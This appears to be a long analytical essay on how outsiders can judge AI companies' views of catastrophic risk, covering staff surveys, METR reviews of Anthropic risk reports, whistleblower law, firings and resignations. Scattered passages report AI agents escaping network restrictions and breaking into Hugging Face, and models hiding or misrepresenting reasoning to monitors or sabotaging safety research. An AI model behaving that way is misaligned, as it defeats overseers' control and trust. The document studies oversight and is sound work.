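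An earlier concession concerned Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given the group $25 million. In May 2026 employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about it at a tense meeting, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group represented its views. The statement came more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, so pressure from staff is the likelier cause.

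*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits employees with his decision to back down. The employees could have pressed him, and he could have backed out, without anyone at OpenAI changing their mind about the dangers of AI.

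The donation also raises a problem for the conduct view, because an outsider has to decide which acts are OpenAI's before inferring the company's beliefs from them. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. The head of a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders, though OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company paid. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that Leading the Future was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, while Brockman had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House on OpenAI's behalf. The accord counts as OpenAI's act because he was authorised to sign it for the company. People who judge a company by its conduct therefore still need some version of the authority view to decide which acts are the company's.

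### Investors' influence

Investors can change what a company does without holding any particular view about the risk. Reuters reported that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future. The investor who spoke to Curi wanted the company to embrace regulation so that it could keep its researchers.

If investors influence how heavily a company weighs a catastrophe, while its safety staff supply the risk estimate, the company can make a decision that neither group would make. Suppose again that it would gain 10 from a release. The safety staff put the risk at 8% and count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. They would release the model only if the risk were below 1%, so they want to hold it back. The investors put the risk higher, at 12%, but count the loss as 100 because they can lose only their stake.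 They would release the model if the risk were below 10%, so they also want to hold it back. The company uses the staff's estimate and the investors' weighting, and releases the model because 8% is below 10%.

An outsider who assumed that the company shared its safety staff's values would conclude that the company put the risk below 1%, although nobody involved put it below 8%. Outsiders can't infer anyone's risk estimate from a decision without knowing whose values shaped it.

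Some acts are easier to interpret because fewer explanations fit them. Digital Trends reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other work that let its most capable models use tools. The pause delayed work on products investors were counting on. OpenAI could hardly justify continuing by arguing that a rival would do the same harm anyway, since the agents were its own. Its managers may have feared a catastrophe or only more bad press, but in either case they must have thought there was a real chance that an agent would get out again.

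## The view that a company has no single judgment and should publish the spread

When a company releases a model based on its safety staff's risk estimate and its investors' values, there may be nobody inside it who holds the view its conduct suggests. One response is to stop looking for a view that belongs to the company. If 60 people at an AI company think a model is safe and 40 think it isn't, perhaps there is nothing more to know about what the company thinks, and saying "the company considers it safe" leaves out the 40 who disagree.

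The philosopher Anthony Quinton took roughly this view in *Social Objects* (1975). He argued that ascribing a belief to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to the members, so anyone who says that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. Margaret Gilbert's example of two college committees with the same members but different official positions is a serious problem for this "summative" view. But her example concerns how a committee comes to have a position. A committee can make "there is too much starch" its position by agreeing to it, but agreeing that a model is safe doesn't make it safer. Outsiders who ask about risk mostly want to know what the people with the evidence think, so they need the members' own beliefs.

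### What a single figure leaves out

Suppose that 51 of a company's 100 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe below 1%, and the other 49 put it above 10%. If a group believes whatever most of its members believe, this company thinks the risk is below 1%. If one of the 51 switches sides, the company has no view, and if a second follows, it thinks the risk is above 10%. (If a group believes only what *all* its members believe, the company had no view to begin with.) The 100 estimates are almost the same in all three cases, so someone who could see them all would be right to make little of the difference.

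An average also hides disagreement. If all 100 researchers at one company put the risk at 5%, while at another 90 put it at 1% and ten put it at 41%, both companies average 5%. An outsider would want to know who those ten are and what they have seen. Subtler ways of pooling probabilities still replace 100 answers with one.

Agreed wording can hide just as much disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence officials jointly estimated that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. After learning that a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he reports that their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, though all of them had accepted the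 wording.

AI companies usually describe catastrophic risk in phrases like those in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), where the ratings for four kinds of danger range from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

In the same report, Anthropic acknowledges that its people disagree about the danger of AI that automates research, writing that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Anthropic (2025) had said much the same about the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. On the authority view, the chief executive could fill this gap by choosing a number. For someone who wants the spread, the quoted statement is among the most informative in the report, but it omits whether the experts' estimates range from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 50%.

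Anthropic has published a range of numbers for at least one danger, that a well-resourced group will create and use a new biological weapon far worse than Covid-19. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, gives Anthropic's estimates as 1–10% that any one such group makes the attempt, 1–10% that an attempt succeeds, and 5–20% per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Anthropic arrived at a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, by multiplying either all the low figures or all the high ones for ten such groups. That 400-fold range is wider than most readers would have guessed from the word "low". But it may describe the uncertainty of one team whose members would all give the same range, and only a record of their separate answers can reveal whether they disagree.

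On this view, a company should publish its decision alongside the separate risk estimates of the people who have seen the evidence, because no one person or group owns the company's risk estimate. The company can still make decisions as a whole. For example, Anthropic can decide to release a model, and a regulator can hold it to that decision.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic collected separate answers from its staff in February 2026, when it had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had built automated tests to rule this out, but the model now did too well on most of them for the results to be useful. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore based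 its judgment mainly on a survey of staff.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as that the model couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it hardly sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had a less favorable view of the model on reflection. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic gave the result as 0 of 16.

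METR looked into the survey when it assessed part of the February report, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

| | Unlikely | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
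|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After the follow-up, by METR's count | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. METR judged this inaccurate but left the complaint out of the main part of its final review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

Anthropic had a decent reason to go back to the five, since contradictory answers often mean that someone has misread a question. But it went back only to people whose answers implied danger, and some of the 11 could have misread the question too. Suppose that 12 of the 16 really think replacement is unlikely and four think it likely, and that a quarter of each group tick the wrong box. The first count is then ten "unlikely" to six "likely". If the company contacts the six, three of them correct themselves and the count becomes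 13 to three. The company doesn't contact the person who wrongly ticked "unlikely", so it counts three people who think replacement is likely when there are four. Checking everybody, or a random few from each side, would have avoided this bias.

Anthropic did publish the spread in the system card, which gives the original split of 11, three and two. The Risk Report alone did not show that nearly a third of the respondents had at first disagreed. By contrast, on another question in the same survey, Anthropic reported staff estimates that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, and apparently saw no need for those answers to agree.

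The survey result had limited practical consequences. Crossing the threshold would have required two safeguards: a security standard that Anthropic already applied to the model, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals of its own. Anthropic wrote something close to that case anyway because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. It called its argument for ruling this out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that a model could cross the threshold in the near future. The survey was also meant to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer, not to serve as a vote. Anthropic was candid about its own uncertainty but less so about how divided the respondents had been.

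METR's most serious complaint about the survey was about the answer options Anthropic offered. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents would tick that box whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%, yet Anthropic used the answers to support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage. It also doubted that respondents could make such estimates well, particularly for a model they had barely used, because its own trials had found that programmers are bad at estimating AI's effect on their work.

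METR rated three other problems as minor. The first was the survey's framing. Its title named the safety level at stake, its introduction told staff that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out, and the crucial question sat under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The second was the follow-up, since people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The third was the sample size of 16. Even if these people had been a random sample and had all sincerely said no, as many as 17% of the technical staff could have said yes, because at that rate a random sample of 16 would still contain no yes answers about one time in 20.

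The survey also didn't cover whether a model could speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous without fully automating research. METR thought this could happen if a model did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose what to study. All 16 respondents could therefore have been right without settling how large the risk was.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone.

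Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement, and because the arrangement was still a trial, Anthropic could veto the whole review as well as remove sensitive details. It removed nothing, and it let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. As long as a company holds a veto, outsiders can learn a good deal from a critical review it allows to be published, but much less from the absence of one.

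By August 2026 Anthropic had largely moved from asking people to measuring models. The new report ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). thezvi describes one of its tests, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of real problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The test excludes problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model that could replace its whole research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic also tracks an index of its models' capabilities to see whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

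A test like this is easier to check than an opinion, but it doesn't end disagreement. Somebody had to choose 85%, and a colleague who would have chosen 65% would think the model was close to the threshold. On thezvi's reading of the report, a substantial number of engineers also now say that AI could fully replace junior employees within several months, which is close to what Anthropic asked the 16 about in February. Anthropic still reports no consensus on the likelihood of a catastrophe from automated research.

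### Publishing the reviewers' doubts

The survey produced a count of opinions but little of the reasoning behind them. Anthropic had done nearly the opposite the year before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would do something on its own that contributed to a later catastrophe, such as quietly spoiling safety research. It called the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published two critical reviews alongside the report, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which it had set up to challenge such arguments. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger signed the internal review.

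Both sets of reviewers accepted the rating but questioned parts of the argument for it. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern, and that they had chosen to publish rather than wait for everyone to agree. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report's lead author recalled that the internal team had seen all the same information and objected to some of the framing but not to the conclusion.

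Written reasons can reveal objections that a rating leaves out. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitoring would probably catch a model with bad intentions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that a model might act on harmful goals more or less by instinct, without spelling anything out in its readable reasoning. The reviewers thought this unlikely in Opus 4, and it lowered their confidence only slightly. An outsider who knew only that the report and both reviews rated the risk "very low" would have missed the objection. It also gets stronger as models improve, whereas the rating applied only to Opus 4 and similar models.

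The published reviews understated the original disagreement. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the faults in between, which improved the report. But readers saw only the disagreement that remained after months of discussion, and people who talk for that long tend to converge. METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. An outside reviewer can ask that on behalf of the public, few of whom would have thought to ask it themselves.

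Anthropic doesn't seem to publish the internal review routinely. For its next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, it gave METR a draft of the stress-testing team's review, which METR (2026) listed as nonpublic evidence. METR also saw an internal review of the February Risk Report that Anthropic kept private. The stress-testing team and other technical employees could read the passages removed from the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and could have objected, but the public can't tell whether any of them did.

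The August report included a review written by Claude. According to thezvi, who shares the concern, Claude warned that a company which knows how it will test a model may end up training the model to pass. Claude has no shares or salary to protect, but Anthropic trained it, so it is not an independent critic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not done so.

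### Interest rates, Iraq and a reactor

Central banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear regulators have all had to decide how much of their experts' disagreement to record and how much to publish.

A company could publish its release decision alongside the spread of its staff's risk estimates, much as the US Federal Reserve does with interest rates. Up to 19 policymakers take part in the Fed's policy meetings, and 12 of them vote on the decision. In January 2012 the Fed also began to publish a chart showing, without names, the rate that each participant, including those without a vote, thought appropriate for the end of each of the next few years.

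The dots also mixed forecasts with preferences. A participant might write down a high interest rate because they expected high inflation, or because they expected moderate inflation but minded it more. An AI company would get the same mixture if it asked its staff whether a model was safe enough. It should first ask for the chance of a specified harm, and only then whether to release the model.

American intelligence agencies name the dissenters, at least in classified documents. In October 2002, their national estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but it also recorded dissents from two departments by name. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence was inadequate to support that conclusion. A central piece of the evidence was a set of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought Iraq wanted for uranium-enrichment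 centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had the government's own centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably for something else, although it accepted the broader conclusion on other grounds.

The public got a different version in an unclassified paper that month, in which the Central Intelligence Agency wrote that "all intelligence experts agree" that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. The paper said "some" specialists doubted that the tubes were for a nuclear programme, but not that these included the government's centrifuge experts. After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. Officials had put the dissent in writing, signed it and sent it to the people who needed it, but the summary that everyone else read still left it out. The stakes were far higher than for Anthropic's Risk Report, but the split among Anthropic's 16 respondents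 also disappeared at the summary stage.

The estimate also stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. That was also wrong, but the State Department's bureau didn't dissent from it. Recording every objection doesn't reveal an error that all of an institution's experts share.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has given individual employees a way to force an official answer. Michael Peck had been its senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. He believed new research on nearby faults showed that an earthquake could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He thought the plant should not run until its owner had shown that the equipment would survive. In 2013 he filed a "differing professional opinion". A panel that had not worked on the original decision examined his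 argument and wrote a report, and a senior official ruled against him. Peck appealed to the agency's top staff official, who rejected the appeal in September 2014.

The NRC then published the file, a month after the Associated Press had revealed the dispute. Readers could now compare Peck's reasons with the replies, but they couldn't tell how many other inspectors agreed with him, because the process records only one person's argument. An AI company that wanted to know both a dissenter's reasons and how many colleagues agreed would need a survey as well as a procedure like this one.

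### Candour, secrets and strategic answers

People at a company may speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read what they say. The Federal Reserve offers some evidence of this. In 1993 it agreed to publish full transcripts of its policy meetings with a delay of about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that policymakers then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, but less experienced members prepared more thoroughly, and the study's measure of influence suggested that this benefit outweighed the conformity.

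Unlike a transcript, a chart of estimates need not name anyone, but anonymity is harder to keep in a small group. In September 2025 one of the Fed's dots was far below the others, and reporters quickly attributed it to Stephen Miran, who had just joined the board and had cast the only vote for a bigger rate cut. A company could reduce this problem by asking more people, leaving out job titles and reporting no group smaller than about ten. It could also have an outside body collect the answers. Anthropic knew which five employees had given unwelcome answers, and an employee who has received a message from management about her answer may give a safer one next time to avoid another message. Keeping the results inside the company would not have removed that pressure.

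Written reasons are more informative than numbers but harder to keep anonymous, because colleagues can often recognise an author from her argument. The pilot avoided this problem by having two people whose job was to criticise sign the internal review. That works for a stress-testing team, but it is much less help to an engineer elsewhere in the company who has seen something odd.

The objection about secrets also applies mainly to reasons, since a figure like "8%" doesn't reveal a trade secret. In the pilot, METR showed how an outsider can check redactions. It read the report with and without the redactions and considered what Anthropic had cut and whether the cuts affected METR's disagreements with the report. It also considered whether Anthropic's stated grounds held up and whether the company had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's. METR found the cuts small, clearly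 marked and justified, and it got Anthropic to publish a summary of one piece of evidence the company had withheld.

The timing of a change in the estimates can reveal confidential information. If the staff's average risk estimate doubled in a month when the company had released nothing, rivals would guess that it had trained something impressive. (Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an unreleased model more capable than any it was selling.) Delaying publication would prevent most of this, though the Fed's five years would be far too long for AI. Anthropic's August report covered events up to a month before publication, and a lag of a few months would probably be enough for estimates.

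Some employees might answer strategically. Someone who wanted the company to slow down could report a 95% risk when she believed it was 5%, and someone about to sell his shares could do the reverse. In a group of 16, her answer would raise the average by more than five percentage points. It would have far less effect on a reader who saw all the answers, because a lone 95% would stand out as an outlier. Five people who agreed on their answers beforehand would be harder to spot. Scoring forecasts would give employees a reason to be honest about events that can be checked within months, but not about human extinction. Secrecy doesn't prevent strategic answers either. Anthropic told its 16 respondents what it would use the survey for, so anyone who wanted a particular outcome knew which answer would favor it.

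The choice of whom to ask can also decide the result. Anthropic had previously surveyed the staff who used its models most. For Opus 4.6 it deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles, because it thought the heaviest users might do work that was unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model can't say much about it. Both points are fair, but a company could exploit the freedom to choose respondents. If 30 safety researchers put a risk at 20% and the company also asks 270 colleagues who put it at 2%, the average falls to 3.8% without anyone changing their mind. To guard against this, the company would have to name the groups before it saw any answers, and report the answers of the people who ran the tests separately from everyone else's.

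## How much disagreement stays hidden, and what the visible part shows

Anthropic asked 16 of its employees what they thought of Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't do that. They hear from employees who resign, sign letters, post on social media or talk to reporters, so they have to guess how closely these people resemble the thousands of colleagues who stay quiet. A sensible guess depends on what employees risk by speaking and who can take that risk.

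### What keeps disagreement in

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, as The Information recounts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) value at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. To an outsider, anyone who signed would have looked the same as someone who left without a complaint.

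Confidentiality agreements are harder to object to, because an AI company has real secrets to protect, including its security weaknesses. But employees have often agreed not to share the evidence that would make a warning convincing. Those who speak publicly therefore tend to make a general plea to slow down or give a probability without explaining it, and outsiders can't tell whether they are reacting to specific evidence, such as a failed test, or just feeling pessimistic.

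Money can also keep people quiet without any special clause. Technology companies usually hand over shares in instalments, and employees who leave early lose the rest. Curi reported that the most sought-after researchers get favourable terms, so the pressure to stay quiet is probably greater on their less famous colleagues.

Some employees are more afraid of losing influence than of losing their jobs. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with Karl Koch, describes a survey of AI company staff that his organisation, AIWI, ran in 2025. One respondent expected using the official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, so a tester who sees something odd may keep quiet because she isn't sure it matters.

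### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people from its safety teams, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). All three had recently expressed alarm in public. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Balesni, still at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so.

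Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

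Wang's case was different. OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She replied that she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access. All three said in an open letter that she had notified an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive message, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

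OpenAI answered on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't describe the breach. In a report carried by KBC as *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, the BBC said it understood that safety concerns weren't the reason for the firings, but it didn't explain how it knew.

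Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. They may have broken a serious rule that OpenAI would have enforced against anyone. OpenAI may instead have used a minor breach to get rid of three critics, or have looked harder for breaches because they were critics. For estimating hidden dissent, though, the true reason matters less than what the remaining staff believe it was. If they don't know what the rules forbid, they will probably also avoid things the rules allow, even if OpenAI is telling the truth and has good legal reasons for withholding the details. thezvi noted that people still at OpenAI had said nothing publicly about the dismissals.

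OpenAI's critics point to earlier dismissals. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board. Sayidali and colleagues also cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. An employee thinking of speaking up may find this pattern discouraging without knowing which explanations are right.

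### What lets it out

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally protects some of these employees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for reports about catastrophic risk, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and send officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that protection from retaliation depends on who makes the report and what it is about.

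| What the person reports | Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of the law, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A smaller danger, or a belief that the company is moving too fast | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

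A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It must also arise in certain ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. It is not yet clear exactly which employees are "responsible" for these risks. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the employee can also sue for damages.

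The exclusion of contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to test models. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was an outside tester of GPT-4 before its release. He thought the testing was inadequate and told OpenAI's board so, and OpenAI removed him from the programme.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act, but not posts on X or calls to journalists. A good deal of dissent may therefore reach directors and officials without outsiders learning of it, even in a year with little press coverage.

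Employees also have to know that a channel exists. In AIWI's survey, 55% of respondents didn't know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that a government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey predates SB 53, which requires employers to notify staff of their rights every year, so awareness has probably improved.

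Protection elsewhere is patchy. A federal bill would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers to the public, even if no law had been broken, but Congress hasn't passed it. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

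The job market protects the best-known researchers more than the law does. Curi describes largely freewheeling policies that let them criticise the industry on X, because companies can't easily replace them. This explains why a handful of people at OpenAI and Anthropic seem able to say almost anything. Fame makes a dismissal easier to survive, but it doesn't rule one out. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni even though they had led an influential paper on monitoring what AI models think. A recruiter or a junior engineer has much less bargaining power, and outsiders rarely hear from such people.

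### Resignations

The most visible dissenters are the people who resign publicly, and they disagree with their companies about different things. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to do similar research. Someone could share his complaint about OpenAI's priorities without thinking that AI companies should stop developing AI.

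Kokotajlo left the industry. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, he said in 2024 that before joining OpenAI he had expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, and that he now saw a 50% chance of it by 2027. He came to expect the technology sooner, which doesn't necessarily mean he came to think it more dangerous.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he said that the world was in peril from AI and a series of other crises, and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter contains no risk estimate, and people who cited it as proof of what Anthropic's staff think about extinction were claiming much more than he wrote.

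Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was much more directly about danger. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". A New York Times report carried by the Irish Times quoted some of his colleagues' reactions. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat. Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public."

Those messages are among the best evidence that private worry is wider than public dissent, because the senders weren't writing for outsiders. But "we all" meant the people in that chat, who may have joined it because they were already worried. There are no leaked messages from, for example, an Anthropic sales team to compare them with.

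Public resignations also leave out people who quit quietly. An engineer who is worried about the risks but wants to avoid publicity may say she needs a rest. Someone who leaves because he thinks the talk of extinction is silly has even less reason to announce it, and reporters are unlikely to contact him.

### Letters and petitions

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven had left OpenAI, four still worked there, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The 13 asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, tolerate open criticism and not punish people who went public after other channels failed.

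All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names. Their anonymity is good evidence that they were afraid, and the letter's complaint that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" explains why. It is little evidence of how many colleagues shared their estimate of the risk. A person could think the chance of catastrophe was tiny and still want colleagues to be free to warn of it.

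"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition, drew far more support. Its signatories wanted the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. More than 1,100 people signed at first, and Wang later counted 1,386. She guessed that this was 8–10% of the leading companies' employees, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000.

If her guess is right, about nine in ten employees didn't sign, and the petition doesn't show why. Some may have disagreed with it, been afraid to sign, or never opened the link. Others may have thought the danger was extreme but doubted that the American government would handle it well.

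Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, so signing it was presumably safer than signing the 2024 letter. Their endorsement also makes the signatures an odd measure of dissent, because an employee who agrees with her company's public position isn't dissenting, although she may doubt that the company means it. Signatures also don't reliably reveal private opinions. For example, two people who had built the case against Sam Altman signed the 2023 OpenAI staff letter.

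### Recordings and anonymous sources

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, has collected recorded testimony from insiders in a project called From Inside. Speakers can explain their reasons in a recording, which they can't do by signing a petition, and listeners can judge how carefully they have thought about them. Recording testimony also takes more nerve than signing. People who contact a group like Palisade, or accept its invitation, are probably more worried than average, so the recordings are nearly useless for estimating how many insiders are afraid and most useful for learning why some are.

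People with more to lose can speak when they are anonymous. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

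This is stronger evidence than a single resignation, because the sources include people who still see the models. They described specific reasons for alarm, such as models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. But some sources worked outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or 2,000. Readers also can't check whether the sources come from several departments or from one worried team, whose members may all be repeating the same test result.

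Neither company denied that its staff were worried. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply included an estimate of how many employees think their company is doing enough about the danger.

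### What the quiet employees may think

In 2025 an OpenAI employee gave a very different picture from the one in the petitions. Commenting on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, he guessed that the "vast majority" of his colleagues didn't regard extinction from AI as a serious possibility, and that a majority probably didn't take artificial general intelligence very seriously either.

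His explanation was mostly mundane. He wrote that people who fear extinction often refuse to join OpenAI, and that many who do join become stressed or feel sidelined and leave. The company had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, hiring whole groups of people from Google and Amazon who brought their old habits. For most people, he said, a job is just a job. He compared them with Amazon employees, few of whom presumably have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones.

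On this account, the employees who stay quiet are less worried than the ones outsiders hear from. No one is silencing them; they don't post about extinction because they have no particular view on it. He also thought, well before the dismissals of October 2026, that OpenAI didn't really sack people for caring about the risk, though he conceded that a few cases were hard to interpret.

It was only a guess, and he knew only his own part of a fast-growing company. People who are worried about their employer also don't tell every colleague. About a dozen employees at several companies told The New York Times about encrypted chats and private dinners that colleagues outside those circles would never have seen. By their account, opinion inside the companies is more alarmed than what reaches the public.

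Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees. Of its 1,000 safety and research staff, 600 are seriously worried and 60 say so in public. Of the other 4,000 employees, 200 are worried and none say so. Worry among the safety and research staff is then ten times as common as their public statements suggest, yet most of the company is calm, since only 800 of the 5,000 employees (16%) are worried. Whether hidden opinion is "more alarmed" depends on whose opinion is meant and what it is compared with.

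Internal dissent can also come from employees who are less worried than their leaders. Dario Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace, and Altman agreed. An Anthropic engineer who thinks the concern is overblown now disagrees with her own chief executive, and she may not want to say so to colleagues who believe they are trying to save everyone's lives. Outsiders seldom look for this kind of hidden disagreement, which would make the staff less alarmed than the company's public statements.

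### Whether opinion has changed since July 2026

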